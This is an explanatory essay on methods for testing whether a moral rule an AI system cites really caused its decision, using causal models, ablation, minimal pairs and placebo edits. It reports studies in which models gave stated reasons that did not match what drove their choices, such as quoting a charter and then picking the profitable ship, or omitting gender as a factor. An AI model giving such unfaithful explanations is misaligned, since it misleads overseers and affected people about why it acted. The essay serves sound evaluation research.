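# Testing whether a cited moral principle actually caused an AI system's decision

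## The systems that cite moral principles, and what it means for one to have decided a case

A cited principle is the moral rule an AI system gives as its reason for a decision. Testing it means finding out whether the rule produced the decision or whether the system would have decided the same way without it, usually because of a judgment it acquired in training. This is part of the wider study of why trained models produce the outputs they do. Most of the methods are ordinary experiments that change one thing, hold the rest constant, and check whether the decision changes.

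*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary therapy assistant with a rule that privacy-sensitive data should be protected. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location counts as sensitive, so the rule applies. The assistant can do little to prevent the harm without disclosing the location, so it does nothing. Suppose the assistant logs the privacy rule as the reason.

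That log entry is true only if the privacy rule contributed to the assistant's decision. The rule exists, covers the case and agrees with what the assistant did, but all of this would hold even if the rule had no effect. For example, the language model inside the assistant (a system that learned to produce text from very large amounts of it) might have picked up from therapy transcripts a habit of continuing the conversation and never phoning anyone. The assistant would then have phoned no one even without the rule. The kind of contribution that counts needs a careful definition, because two causes can each be enough to produce the same decision.

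Moral reasons of this kind are common in systems that people already use. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 language models and sorted the refusals by the reason stated in the text. An ethical reason appeared in 70% of them, no reason in 23%, the provider's policy in 6% and a lack of ability in 1%. Models varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Another language model did the sorting, and it agreed with human labels on 72 of 77 refusals in a check. The sorting was based only on wording, which can't show how many of the ethical reasons were true.

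### Where the principle sits

How one tests a citation depends first on where the system keeps the rule.

Some designs store the rule in a separate rule layer, which applies explicit rules by logic or code and works beside a learned component, such as a neural network. The therapy assistant has this design. One module applies the rules and lists the permitted kinds of action, a learned module picks an action from the list, and a guard blocks anything outside it. A tester can delete the privacy rule and rerun the case, change the rules' order of priority, give the layer a different fact, or switch the whole layer off. The layer can also keep an execution trace, a record of which rules fired, on which inputs and in which order.

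The design of such a system doesn't guarantee that its citations are true, because the learned component still acts both before and after the rule is applied. Jahn and colleagues continue their example with a human overseer correcting the idle assistant, which gains a second rule that foreseeable harm must be reported. This rule outranks privacy. Now the patient writes the same message and adds a plea not to intervene. A third rule tells the assistant to follow patients' explicit wishes, and nothing ranks that rule against the duty to report. The layer therefore permits both courses, and the learned module chooses between them. If the assistant calls for help and cites the duty to report, the rule did make that option permissible, but the learned module chose it. The learned component can also affect whether a rule applies in the first place. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker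 and Donaldson (2021) propose a design in which logic states the ethical principle and derives from it a proposition that must be true if the action is to be ethical. Machine learning then judges whether the proposition is in fact true, which is an empirical question. Learning makes no normative judgments in this design, but if it misjudges the facts, it will trigger a sound rule in the wrong case.

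A principle can also appear in the text that a language model receives at run time, such as an operator's instructions or the policy document given to a guard model, which checks other systems' messages for violations. A tester can delete, reword or move a clause in this text within minutes, without retraining the model. But deleting a clause does not remove what the model learned earlier. *LPG* (2026), a paper on guard models that read their rules at run time, reports that some of these models give the same verdict on an unsafe message even after the rule it violates is deleted. It attributes this to the position of the text and the models' prior notions of what unsafe content looks like. Such a verdict depends little on the policy the model was given.

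Finally, a developer can train the principle into the weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long document on the values it wants them to have. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training, and Claude models use it to write training conversations and rank possible responses. The previous version was a list of standalone principles. The new one mostly explains reasons, so that the models can apply broad principles to cases nobody foresaw, but it keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes matters. Anthropic concedes that specific rules make a model's actions easier to test. A tester can work out from a bright-line rule which change in the facts should reverse the decision, but not from an instruction like "act with good judgment about harm".

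A model's weights also contain no clause that could be deleted. The nearest equivalent is to train two copies of a model, one on the principle and one without it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) did this with a fictional Charter of seven clauses for choosing which trading ship to send on a run. One copy trained on a large body of documents about the Charter, and the control copy trained on the same amount of unrelated text. Both then trained on worked examples that demonstrated five of the clauses. The control followed those five as well as the Charter-trained copy did. So if the Charter-trained copy had cited one of them, the documents would not have made the difference, because the examples were enough. The documents did matter for the two clauses that had no examples in this last stage. The larger model followed those clauses 53% of the time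 with the documents and 19% without them.

### Conforming to a rule and following it

The distinction between acting as a rule requires and acting because of the rule is much older than AI. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a merchant who charges everyone the same fixed price, even a child. His customers are served honestly, but this does not show that he acts from honesty, since in a busy market his own advantage requires the same prices. The philosopher Velleman contrasts two shopkeepers who both give correct change. One does so to attract customers, while the other would rather cheat and gives correct change solely because cheating is forbidden.

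Kant thought the merchant a fairly easy case, because a self-interested motive is easy to tell from duty. He found it much harder when a person directly likes doing what duty asks, as with someone who enjoys helping others. To separate the two motives, he imagined that grief had extinguished the person's sympathy and considered whether they would still help. Like a laboratory experiment, this removes the rival influence to test whether the rule can produce the action alone. Kant thought the distinction mattered because conformity without the right ground is "only contingent and precarious", since a different motive will produce lawful actions now and then and unlawful ones more often.

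*Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (Quine, 1970) distinguishes rules that fit behavior from rules that guide it. Quine imagines two English grammars that pick out exactly the same sentences as well-formed. Danish boys in one school learn English by the first grammar, boys in another school learn it by the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* the speech of all the boys because both describe it accurately. Each *guides* only the boys who learned it, because a rule guides speech only if it helps cause it. When an AI system cites a moral principle as its reason for a decision, it implies that the principle guided the decision. Evidence that the system's decisions agree with the principle shows only that the principle fits them.

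Quine held that a rule guides a person only if the person knows the rule and can state it, and he distrusted the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that native speakers are guided by rules they cannot state. He did not rule it out, but he asked what evidence could favour one system of rules over another that yields the same sentences. He answered that the evidence must lie in further dispositions, observable in specified circumstances. Asking the speakers which rules guide them would not be enough, since that is the question that needs a test. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered these arguments, and disagrees with it. A tester of AI systems can demand the same kind of evidence without taking a side, because a principle in a model's weights might also guide the model without the model being able to state it.

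A language model's ability to state a rule is poor evidence that the rule guides its decisions. In another part of the trading-ship study, Baines and colleagues trained a model on documents about the Charter and then on 8,192 examples in which following the Charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. On new cases where the two led to different choices, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by cases that favoured profit over the Charter, the rate fell to 13%. Yet in ordinary conversation the two models discussed and endorsed the Charter about equally. In a variant with reinforcement learning (training by reward), models sometimes quoted the Charter word for word in their written reasoning and then picked the profitable ship.

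These models are easier to test than Quine's schoolboys in one respect. Quine's two grammars agree on every sentence, so no list of accepted sentences could distinguish them. The Charter and the profit motive agreed on the training examples but disagreed elsewhere. Most rules and learned judgments in real systems probably also agree on some cases and disagree on others, and the cases where they disagree are much more useful to a tester than any number where they agree.

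### Faithful, plausible and correct

Interpretability researchers call an explanation faithful when it reports what actually produced the output, and plausible when it convinces a reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a fluent, persuasive explanation can miss the computations that influenced the output. The reasons models give for refusing deserve particular caution because, as *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) points out, developers have trained models to use the language of these reasons when refusing. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a model should get credit for writing a good, well-written reason, but not for having explained its decision.

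Whether a stated reason actually caused a decision can matter legally. A US lender that turns down a loan application must send the applicant its principal reasons. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) read the regulation and its purpose as requiring that those reasons reflect the real basis of the decision. An applicant who gets a plausible but false reason may waste time fixing the wrong thing.

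Neither property determines whether the decision was morally correct. The idle therapy assistant may well have logged its true reason, the privacy rule, even though it should have reported the danger. The reverse also happens when an assistant calls emergency services and cites the duty to report foreseeable harm, but actually calls whenever a message contains the word "hurt". The call is right, but the cited reason is false. The next patient, who describes the same plan in other words, gets no help, which is what Kant's "precarious" means in practice. People who disagree about how far privacy should yield to safety can still agree on whether the privacy rule caused the decision, which is all a test of the citation can establish.

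Researchers disagree about what a faithful explanation has to do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that it should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This is a practical test, and failing it counts against an explanation. But a rule that merely fits the model's behavior can pass, just as either of Quine's grammars predicts what all the boys will say. Prediction is therefore weaker evidence than intervention that a rule caused a decision. Shanklin and colleagues show that established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They trace this to choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open, such as what the explanation claims about the model and which comparisons bear on that claim. It therefore makes sense to write down the claim before choosing the measure, since "the privacy rule influenced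 this decision" and "the assistant would have acted differently without the privacy rule" call for different tests. Any test must also be able to produce evidence against the explanation, a condition that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls independence. Rereading the stated reason to see whether it makes sense doesn't meet this condition.

### What a tester can see and change

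Most tests use a few operations. One is ablation, which removes or disables one part of a system, such as the privacy rule, to see what changes. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) recommends ablating any rule that an explanation cites as decisive. If the model's confidence barely changes, that counts against the explanation.

A minimal pair is two versions of a case that differ only in the feature under test. The therapy assistant's rules let a patient's explicit wish override privacy, so a tester could send the message about the park once unchanged and once with a sentence asking the assistant to tell the patient's sister where he is. The privacy rule forbids disclosure only in the first version. If the assistant does nothing both times, that is some evidence that privacy was not the reason.

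The flip rate is the share of decisions that change after an intervention. If a tester runs 200 cases with a rule and again without it, and 60 decisions change, the flip rate is 30%. Language models often answer the same question differently on different runs, so that figure means little without the flip rate for a placebo edit, a change of the same size that should not affect the decision.

Which of these a tester can carry out depends on access. With only outputs, such as a log of past decisions and their stated reasons, a tester can look for cases where the rule applied but the system decided against it. One such case is enough to show that the rule does not always control the outcome. A log in which every decision agrees with the rule shows only that the rule fits the decisions. The trading-ship models show the risk of relying on routine outputs, since only cases built to set the Charter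 against profit told the two apart.

At the next level, testers can edit inputs and rules. This allows minimal pairs and, where the rule is written down and accessible, ablation. A company that runs a chatbot on another firm's model usually has this access to its own instructions. An outside auditor may be able to change the user's message but not the hidden instructions above it, and is then partly limited to studying outputs.

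Access to internals covers the network's weights, the values it computes on a given input, the code of the rule layer and, at best, the means to retrain. It permits the most direct interventions, but the internal values are long lists of unlabeled numbers, and finding the ones that correspond to a rule is a research task in itself. How much access a tester needs depends on where the principle is stored. A tester who can edit the inputs can already do a proper ablation of a rule in the prompt by removing it. If the principle is in the weights, the same tester can change only the case or the surrounding text, and removing the principle requires access to internals or a second training run.

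## Stating the causal claim and the rival explanations

"The rule decided it" is too vague to test. It could mean that the system would have decided otherwise without the rule, that the rule was enough to produce the decision by itself, or that the facts of the case led to the decision through the rule and not along some other path. For the same decision, one of these claims can be true when another is false.

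### An invented hospital assistant

The example here is invented. A hospital's phone assistant refuses to tell a caller a patient's diagnosis and cites the rule "do not disclose without consent". Three quantities determine what it does. E is 1 if the rule is enabled and 0 if someone has switched it off. T is 1 if the system recognises that consent is missing. L is a score for refusing, between 0 and 1, which a neural network has learned to compute from the call. If R = 1 stands for a refusal, then:

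R = 1 if (E = 1 and T = 1) or L ≥ 0.5; otherwise R = 0.

This is a structural equation, with an effect on the left and its causes on the right. It describes what would happen to the effect if someone changed a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains the idea with a gas grill, where the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter. Someone could pour kerosene into the grill and light it with a match. The meat would then cook according to the new flame, but the gas knob would stay where it was. Intervening on a variable means overriding its equation in this way and leaving the other equations unchanged.

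Testing whether the rule caused a refusal requires an intervention, because a pattern in the hospital's logs could have another explanation. Callers who lack consent may also tend to be strangers with odd questions, whose learned scores are high anyway, so the assistant might refuse most of them even if the rule did nothing. Setting E to 0 for one call doesn't change its learned score, so any change in the answer comes from the rule.

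Now suppose two people call, neither with consent on record. Caller A has L = 0.8 and caller B has L = 0.3. The assistant refuses both and cites the rule to both. With E set to 0, A's score stays above 0.5 and the assistant still refuses, but B's score falls below 0.5 and the assistant tells B the diagnosis. The rule was therefore necessary for B's refusal but not for A's. With E back at 1 and L set to 0 for both callers, the assistant refuses both, so the rule was sufficient on its own in both cases.

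Lawyers call the calculation with E = 0 the but-for test because it checks whether the outcome would have happened but for the cause. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, notes that the test has been known to be flawed since at least 1925. It misses a cause when a backup would have produced the same outcome (preemption) or when two active causes were each enough (overdetermination), as with caller A. So the rule may still have contributed to the decision even if it was not necessary.

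### Necessary, sufficient, and by way of the rule

Tian and Pearl (2013) quantify the first two claims in *Probabilities of Causation*. The probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred. Suppose 100 people call without consent, 60 like A and 40 like B. With the rule on, the assistant refuses all 100. It would have told 40 of them the diagnosis without the rule, so the probability of necessity is 0.4. With the rule off, the assistant refuses 60 and tells 40. Switching the rule on would make it refuse those 40 too, so the probability of sufficiency is 1.

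Tian and Pearl could mostly give only upper and lower bounds on probabilities of causation, since nobody can both take an aspirin and not take it for the same headache. By contrast, a tester of AI systems can run the same call through the assistant twice, once with the rule and once without it, though the system's own randomness can still make the two runs differ.

A rule can also be necessary without being sufficient. If the therapy assistant had no duty to report danger, the privacy rule would have forbidden its call for help. Even with that duty, the learned module could still choose not to call.

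Tests of the two claims also give different results. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had eight language models match invented clients with financial advisors and rate the risk of prompts, naming the three factors that influenced them most. To measure necessity, the researchers changed each factor alone and counted how often the output changed. To measure sufficiency, they kept each factor while hiding or deleting the other changeable ones, and counted how often the output stayed the same. They then ranked the cited factors by each measure. For advisors, the two rankings agreed only weakly, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.35 depending on the model, where 1 would mean the same order. For prompts, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.87.

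*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) formally distinguishes being sufficient in the actual case from being sufficient in every case. Enabling the rule is enough to stop A and B because they lack consent, but it is not enough to stop a caller whose consent is on file. The rule together with recognised missing consent (E = 1 and T = 1) is enough to stop any caller, whatever the learned score.

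The third claim is about how missing consent affects the decision. So far L has been a fixed number, but the network computes it from the same call, so missing consent might affect the decision through both the rule and the score L. Suppose A's score is 0.8 only because consent is missing and would otherwise be 0.2. If the tester puts consent on record, T becomes 0, L becomes 0.2, and A hears the diagnosis. This isn't good evidence for the rule, because the change altered both T and L.

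To test one path, a tester changes what passes along it and holds the other path at its original value. Here the tester shows the rule layer a record with consent while the network still receives the original call. A's score stays at 0.8 and the assistant still refuses, so the path through the rule was not needed. If B's score is 0.3 either way, the same change gets B the diagnosis. Only the rule layer's input changed, so B's refusal came through the rule. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, works out the general method and connects it to discrimination law, where one court asked whether an employer "would have taken the same action" had the employee been of a different race and everything else the same. Pearl's version separates the direct influence of sex on hiring from any influence it has through qualifications.

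How the rule caused the decision matters even when the but-for test succeeds. If the hospital's rule is a sentence in a language model's instructions and deleting it gets B the diagnosis, the sentence may still have worked only because the word "disclose" made the model refuse every question about patients. In that case the rule's text was necessary for the refusal, but the missing consent had nothing to do with it, and a caller with consent would also have been refused.

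### The rivals

The usual rival explanation is that the system's learned judgment, not the cited rule, produced the refusal. That judgment may depend on factors the system never mentions. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a medical question on which the patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect on a Claude model's answers (0.32, against 0.10 for the next factor), but the model's explanations never mentioned it.

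A second rule may also have been enough to produce the decision. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives a case from US public housing, where a family is ineligible if it has net assets over $100,000 or owns a suitable home. A family fails both tests, and a language model cites only the assets when explaining the denial. The explanation is true, but if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it is denied again because of the home. A tester who disabled the asset rule would see no change either, and might wrongly conclude that the model made up the citation. Arunkumar wrote seven such rule systems as code and checked every combination of circumstances. In six of them, when a denial had several reasons, addressing just one almost never reversed it. In the seventh, a set of GitHub access rules, the reasons shared a condition, and addressing any one was enough.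 Arunkumar could work this out from the policies before any model wrote an explanation, and a tester with a written policy can do the same.

A word or phrase can change a verdict even when it is irrelevant to the rule. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), four models judged who was at fault in 2,939 everyday disputes from Reddit. Adding a sentence like "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" led them to blame the narrator more often. One could object that this cue is relevant, since other people's opinions are weak evidence about fault. That objection is harder to make when a phone assistant refuses every request containing the word "diagnosis".

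The order of the options can affect which one a system picks. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), researchers asked a small model, Phi-3-mini, what energy a radiator gives off, with "heat" as option A. It answered A, and kept answering A when they rotated the options so that "heat" was B, C or D. Effects this large are not the norm, though. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), the average bias toward the first option was about 2 percentage points, and 82.7% of question-model pairs gave the same answer in all 33 draws. An easy remedy is to present both orders, which *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) calls standard practice.

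The last rival explanation is chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switch between refusing and complying when only the random seed changes. The rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1 (temperature is the setting that controls randomness).

For each possible influence, the table gives the predictions for the hospital call if that influence alone produced the refusal. "Chance" means that the learned score varies around 0.5 from run to run.

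| What produced the refusal | Tester puts consent on record | Tester disables the rule | Tester tries other callers without consent | Tester sets the learned score well below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cited rule | Discloses | Discloses | Refuses all of them | Still refuses |
| Learned judgment | Still refuses, unless the score depends on consent | Still refuses | Refuses only those with high scores | Discloses |
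| Another rule, such as "no diagnoses by phone" | Still refuses, unless that rule also concerns consent | Still refuses | Refuses only those the other rule covers | Still refuses |
| A cue word in the prompt | Still refuses if the word remains | Still refuses, unless the word was in the rule's text | Refuses only when the word occurs | Discloses |
| Order of the options | Still refuses while the order stays the same | Still refuses | Answers change with the order | Discloses |
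| Chance | Changes as often as a plain rerun | Changes as often as a plain rerun | Same caller gets different answers on different runs | Discloses on every run |

Disabling the cited rule separates it from most of its rivals. Putting consent on record is a weaker test, because a learned judgment that is sensitive to consent would respond to the record just as the rule does. Even with the rule disabled, ruling out chance takes repeated runs, and ruling out the effect of a cue word inside the rule takes rewording it. Setting the learned score low separates rules from everything that acts through the network, but distinguishing a sensible learned judgment from an automatic response to one word takes a range of cases.

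### What to fix before the test

Before running the test, the tester should write down, next to the causal claim, which result would count against it. Otherwise, a defender of the citation can keep the claim whatever happens. If caller A still gets a refusal with the rule disabled, the defender can reply that the rule and the learned judgment were each enough on their own. If the refusal disappears, the defender can count that as success. "The rule was necessary for B" fails if B still gets a refusal with the rule off. "The rule was sufficient for A" fails if A is told the diagnosis with the rule on and the score at 0.

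The list of variables belongs in that note too. As *Causes and Explanations* points out, a causal claim is true only relative to a model, and two closely related models can disagree about whether one event caused another. If the hospital also has a rule against giving diagnoses by phone and the tester's equation leaves it out, the prediction for B is wrong. Adding that rule after a disappointing result may be correct, but the revised equation is a new hypothesis and needs its own test.

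A tester can measure the outcome by counting verdicts or by tracking the probability the model gives to each answer, and the two measures may disagree. In the radiator example, the verdict was wrong in all three rotated orders, yet the model still gave "heat" probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32. If disabling a rule lowers the probability of refusing from 0.97 to 0.80, the model will usually still refuse. That result supports the claim that the rule had some influence, but not the claim that it was necessary. A tester who checks both measures and reports whichever one changed gives the rule two chances to pass the test.

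The size of the edit also changes the result. The necessity score of the first-cited factor was 0.311 when Pawar and colleagues replaced a risky passage with another of the same kind, and 0.706 when they substituted a contrasting kind of risk. They counted a one-point move on a five-point risk scale as a changed output, and a stricter definition could only have lowered the scores.

Testers should measure the noise threshold on the system and cases they will test, using reruns and placebo edits. In the Reddit study, the models' verdicts changed on 4–13% of disputes when they received the same text again. Trivial edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is mostly within that range, while retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. In that study, an 8% flip rate after removing a rule would be weak evidence that the rule affected the verdicts. The instability was also concentrated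 in morally ambiguous disputes, so a threshold measured on easy cases would be too low for hard ones.

A single run is not enough, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) says of tests of models' self-explanations in general. *The Instability of Safety* puts the error from judging a prompt on one run at 7.6% and recommends at least ten runs. For the hospital, suppose B hears the diagnosis in 5% of runs even with the rule on. If the rule had no effect, 4 or more disclosures in 20 runs with the rule off would occur less than 2% of the time, so 4 is a reasonable threshold for "the rule had some effect". Showing that the rule was necessary for refusing B takes far more than 4, since 4 disclosures in 20 would mean that B usually gets a refusal even without the rule.

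## Changing the facts that trigger the rule

The simplest direct test is to change the case without changing the system. If an assistant says it refused because consent was missing, a tester can add consent to the case and see whether the assistant still refuses. Psychologists have used the same method on people, whose stated reasons for a moral judgment may have little to do with how they reached it.

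In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006), Cushman, Young and Hauser had volunteers read 32 short scenarios and rate each harmful act or failure to act from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). Two scenarios were easy controls, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed either. The other 30 formed 18 matched pairs, with some scenarios used in more than one pair. In one scenario, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into the path of a boxcar, which slows it and saves five people. Three other scenarios are each paired with this one. Jeff fails to pull a lever that would keep the man from dropping, which tests whether people judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions. Frank pushes the man by hand, which adds physical contact. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar to a side track, saving the five, and also drops the man onto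 that track, so he foresees the death but doesn't need it to save them.

Six pairs tested each of the three principles (action, contact and intention). Among 332 participants, ratings differed significantly in the predicted direction in 17 of the 18 pairs, though in 15 pairs the average difference was less than one point.

The researchers then showed participants some of their own pairs of ratings and asked for a justification. They counted a justification as sufficient if it named a difference between the cases that could account for the ratings. Of the justifications people gave, 81% were sufficient for the action pairs, 60% for the contact pairs and 32% for the intention pairs. In 17% of the intention justifications, people denied any moral difference between two cases they had rated differently. Most participants could not state the intention principle, although their ratings followed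 it.

Cushman and colleagues note that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it, because a person who names the right principle may have worked it out only after seeing the two ratings side by side. A language model that writes its reason after its verdict could do the same. They also call any single factor that consistently changes the verdict a "principle", whatever the mechanism. But an AI system that cites a rule is making a claim about the mechanism, and a matched pair alone can't test that claim.

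### Writing the pairs

The tester starts by splitting the rule into its conditions. The invented hospital's rule, "do not disclose without consent", has at least three: the caller wants health information about a patient, the caller is not that patient, and the patient has not consented. The rule forbids disclosure only when all three hold, so the tester writes a minimal pair for each. In the first, the caller asks about visiting hours instead of the diagnosis. In the second, the caller is the patient. In the third, the record contains the patient's consent.

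Before running the test, the tester works out what decision the rule requires in each edited case, because changing a condition does not always change that decision. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, give the example of an application that requires both residency and employment. If the applicant has no job, correcting the residency record does not change the required decision. They built their test cases from contracts and eligibility rules, editing one piece of evidence at a time by deleting, reversing, replacing, weakening or strengthening it. Of 978 test edits, 495 left the condition as it was, 256 changed the condition but not the required decision, and 227 changed both. So 53% of the edits that changed a condition left the required decision unchanged, though the share may differ in ordinary cases that were not constructed for testing.

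An unchanged decision therefore counts against a cited rule only if the rule required a change. When the rule is written down and the facts are known, a tester can check this by holding the other conditions constant and trying each possible value of the one under test. Zhang and colleagues allow three values: satisfied, not satisfied and unknown. In the hospital case, deleting the line "patient declined to share" makes consent unknown, and the rule still forbids disclosure unless another line records consent.

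Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to judge, from the original case alone, whether editing a given fact could change the required decision. It was right on 68% of 207 test cases, against 60% for the same model without the training. No edit mattered in 122 of the cases, so always answering "no" would have scored 59%. A tool like this could help rank facts in a long file, but it can't replace working through the rule. It predicts what the rule requires, which may differ from what a particular system does.

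People should then check each pair. Three reviewers in the same study independently examined 400 randomly chosen pairs and judged the condition under test before learning what the edit was meant to do. The edits worked as intended in 97% of the pairs, but the label recording whether the condition held after the edit was correct in only 91%. The researchers corrected the errors before running their experiments. A hospital tester could give reviewers both versions of a call and ask them to list every difference and say which of the three conditions hold in each. If an edit adds "the patient's daughter, who has consent on file" to a call from a stranger, the reviewers should notice that it also changed who is calling.

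### Placebo edits and the noise floor

Even a checked pair differs in more than the fact, because a new fact needs new words. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call such an edit a compound treatment, an epidemiological term for an intervention that combines several changes. They tested 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender was irrelevant. A small model changed its answer on 14.9% of them when the gender was swapped, and on 14.1% when one sentence was reworded instead, with the same share of the text changed. The difference was well within chance, so the first figure alone could be misread as gender bias. A larger model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording, a small but statistically detectable difference.

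The rewording is a placebo edit, and the real edit has to flip the decision more often than the placebo does. The two edits must be the same size, because larger rewordings can flip more decisions. One model changed 6% of its answers on whether a patient could manage at home when Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of the clinical case, and 14% when they reworded 60%. They had another language model rewrite each case, aiming to bring the share of changed text within half a percentage point of the target. This worked for nearly all the small edits but for only 22% of those that changed more than a fifth of the text, which is a good reason to keep the edit under test short.

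Rerunning the unchanged text also gives a floor, but it's too low. Yang and colleagues reanalyzed a published medical benchmark and found that 14 of 24 effects exceeded the variation between reruns, but 12 of those disappeared when compared with matched rewordings. Across all their measures for that benchmark, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. All five involved the smaller model and edits that added expressive language such as "really" and exclamation marks.

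A strict floor could also hide real effects, so Yang and colleagues included a case where they knew the answer should change. They swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases. The hospital tester can run a similar check by asking the assistant, before and after the edit, whether the record shows consent for this caller. If the answer stays the same, the assistant missed the new fact, and the tester can't tell from an unchanged refusal whether consent mattered.

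A fact can affect a decision even when the result is below the floor. Rewordings sometimes change the meaning slightly, which raises the floor, and flip rates don't capture changes too small to reverse a verdict. When Yang and colleagues changed biographies from male to female, a model's log-odds of labeling the person a professor rather than a nurse fell by about half a unit, but the share of changed answers was only 0.7 percentage points above the placebo's. They recommend comparing the probabilities of each answer, which some companies don't provide for their commercial models.

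Rewording can have much larger effects when the decision is a moral dilemma. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, placed nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors a chemical plant with a developing leak and has instructions to wait for legal review. The researchers worded each scenario five ways, keeping every morally relevant fact and number the same, and ran each wording 100 times at each of five levels of severity. For eight of the nine models, switching from one wording to another changed how often the model chose a given action by more than 50 percentage points at one or more severity levels, and the largest difference was 99 points.

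In a separate experiment on insider trading, one model's violation rate ranged from 0% with certain company names to 88.7% in other versions of the same scenario. Even with nothing changed, the rates varied by 3 to 10 percentage points between batches of 300 runs, and lowering the temperature to 0 did not reduce this variation.

These gaps are not comparable with the 14% flip rate in the medical questions. Libert and colleagues chose dilemmas with two defensible answers, rewrote the whole text and reported the gap between the most extreme wordings, while Yang and colleagues averaged over small edits. The hospital's floor could be anywhere between the two, so the tester has to measure it on the hospital's own calls. Published cases may give a floor that is too low, because models may recognize them. Three models never committed insider trading in 27,000 altered runs, and Libert and colleagues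 could not tell whether they were robust or had learned to recognize a well-known scenario.

With one wording per version, a tester may mistake an effect of wording for an effect of consent. It's safer to write several wordings of the call with consent and several without. Suppose five wordings without consent produce refusal rates of 92%, 88%, 95%, 60% and 90% over 100 runs each. The mean is 85% and the variance of the five rates is 0.0202. Some of that variance comes from the limited number of runs. Libert and colleagues estimate this part as p(1 − p)/n, where p is the mean rate and n is the number of runs per wording, and subtract it. Here it is 0.85 × 0.15 / 100 = 0.0013. The remaining variance of 0.0189 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points due to wording. If the mean refusal rate with consent is 75%, the 10-point drop could easily be a wording effect. If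 the mean with consent is 10%, wording is a very unlikely explanation.

### Running the pairs and comparing flip rates

Suppose the tester collects 100 calls that the assistant refused, citing consent each time. The tester makes two versions of each call, one with consent on record and a placebo of equal size, and has the assistant answer each version ten times. The tester then takes the majority verdict for each version and counts how many differ from the original refusal.

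If the consent edit flips 62 calls and the placebo flips 9, consent clearly mattered to many of these refusals. If the consent edit flips 12 and the placebo flips 9, the tester should compare the calls that only one of the edits flipped. Suppose 8 flipped only with the consent edit and 5 only with the placebo. If the two edits were equally likely to cause such a flip, a split at least this favorable to consent would occur about 29% of the time, so the result isn't evidence that consent mattered.

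The placebo also corrects for how the tester chose the calls. All 100 began as refusals, and some were probably borderline calls that the assistant would have answered on another run. Those calls can flip after any edit, and without the placebo the tester would attribute their flips to consent. Rerunning the originals ten times before the test and dropping the unstable calls also helps, but then the result applies only to stable refusals.

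A tester who checks many conditions will find some apparent effects by chance. For the medical benchmark, Yang and colleagues ran tests in groups of 12 and applied the standard Bonferroni correction, dividing the usual 5% threshold by 12. With the same correction, each of the hospital's three pairs would have to pass at about 1.7%.

### Facts the explanation leaves out

So far the tester has edited only facts that the rule mentions, but a system may also respond to facts it never cites. *Walk the Talk?* offers a way to search for them. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model preferred the older applicant, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and traits, but never gender.

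The method extends this to every concept in a question, where a concept is something like "the candidates' ages" rather than a particular word. A second language model lists the concepts, proposes plausible alternative values and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The effect of a concept is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's answer distributions before and after the change, averaged over the alternative values. This divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The researchers then count how often the model's explanations imply that each concept mattered. They measure the explanations' faithfulness by how strongly these counts correlate with the concepts' effects.

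Running each question hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, so the method also pools evidence across questions. It assumes that related concepts have effects of similar size, since a model with a gender bias will probably show it on more than one application. Pooling makes estimates steadier, but it can make an unusual effect in a single question look smaller than it is, so a tester investigating one disputed refusal should rely on repeated runs of that case instead.

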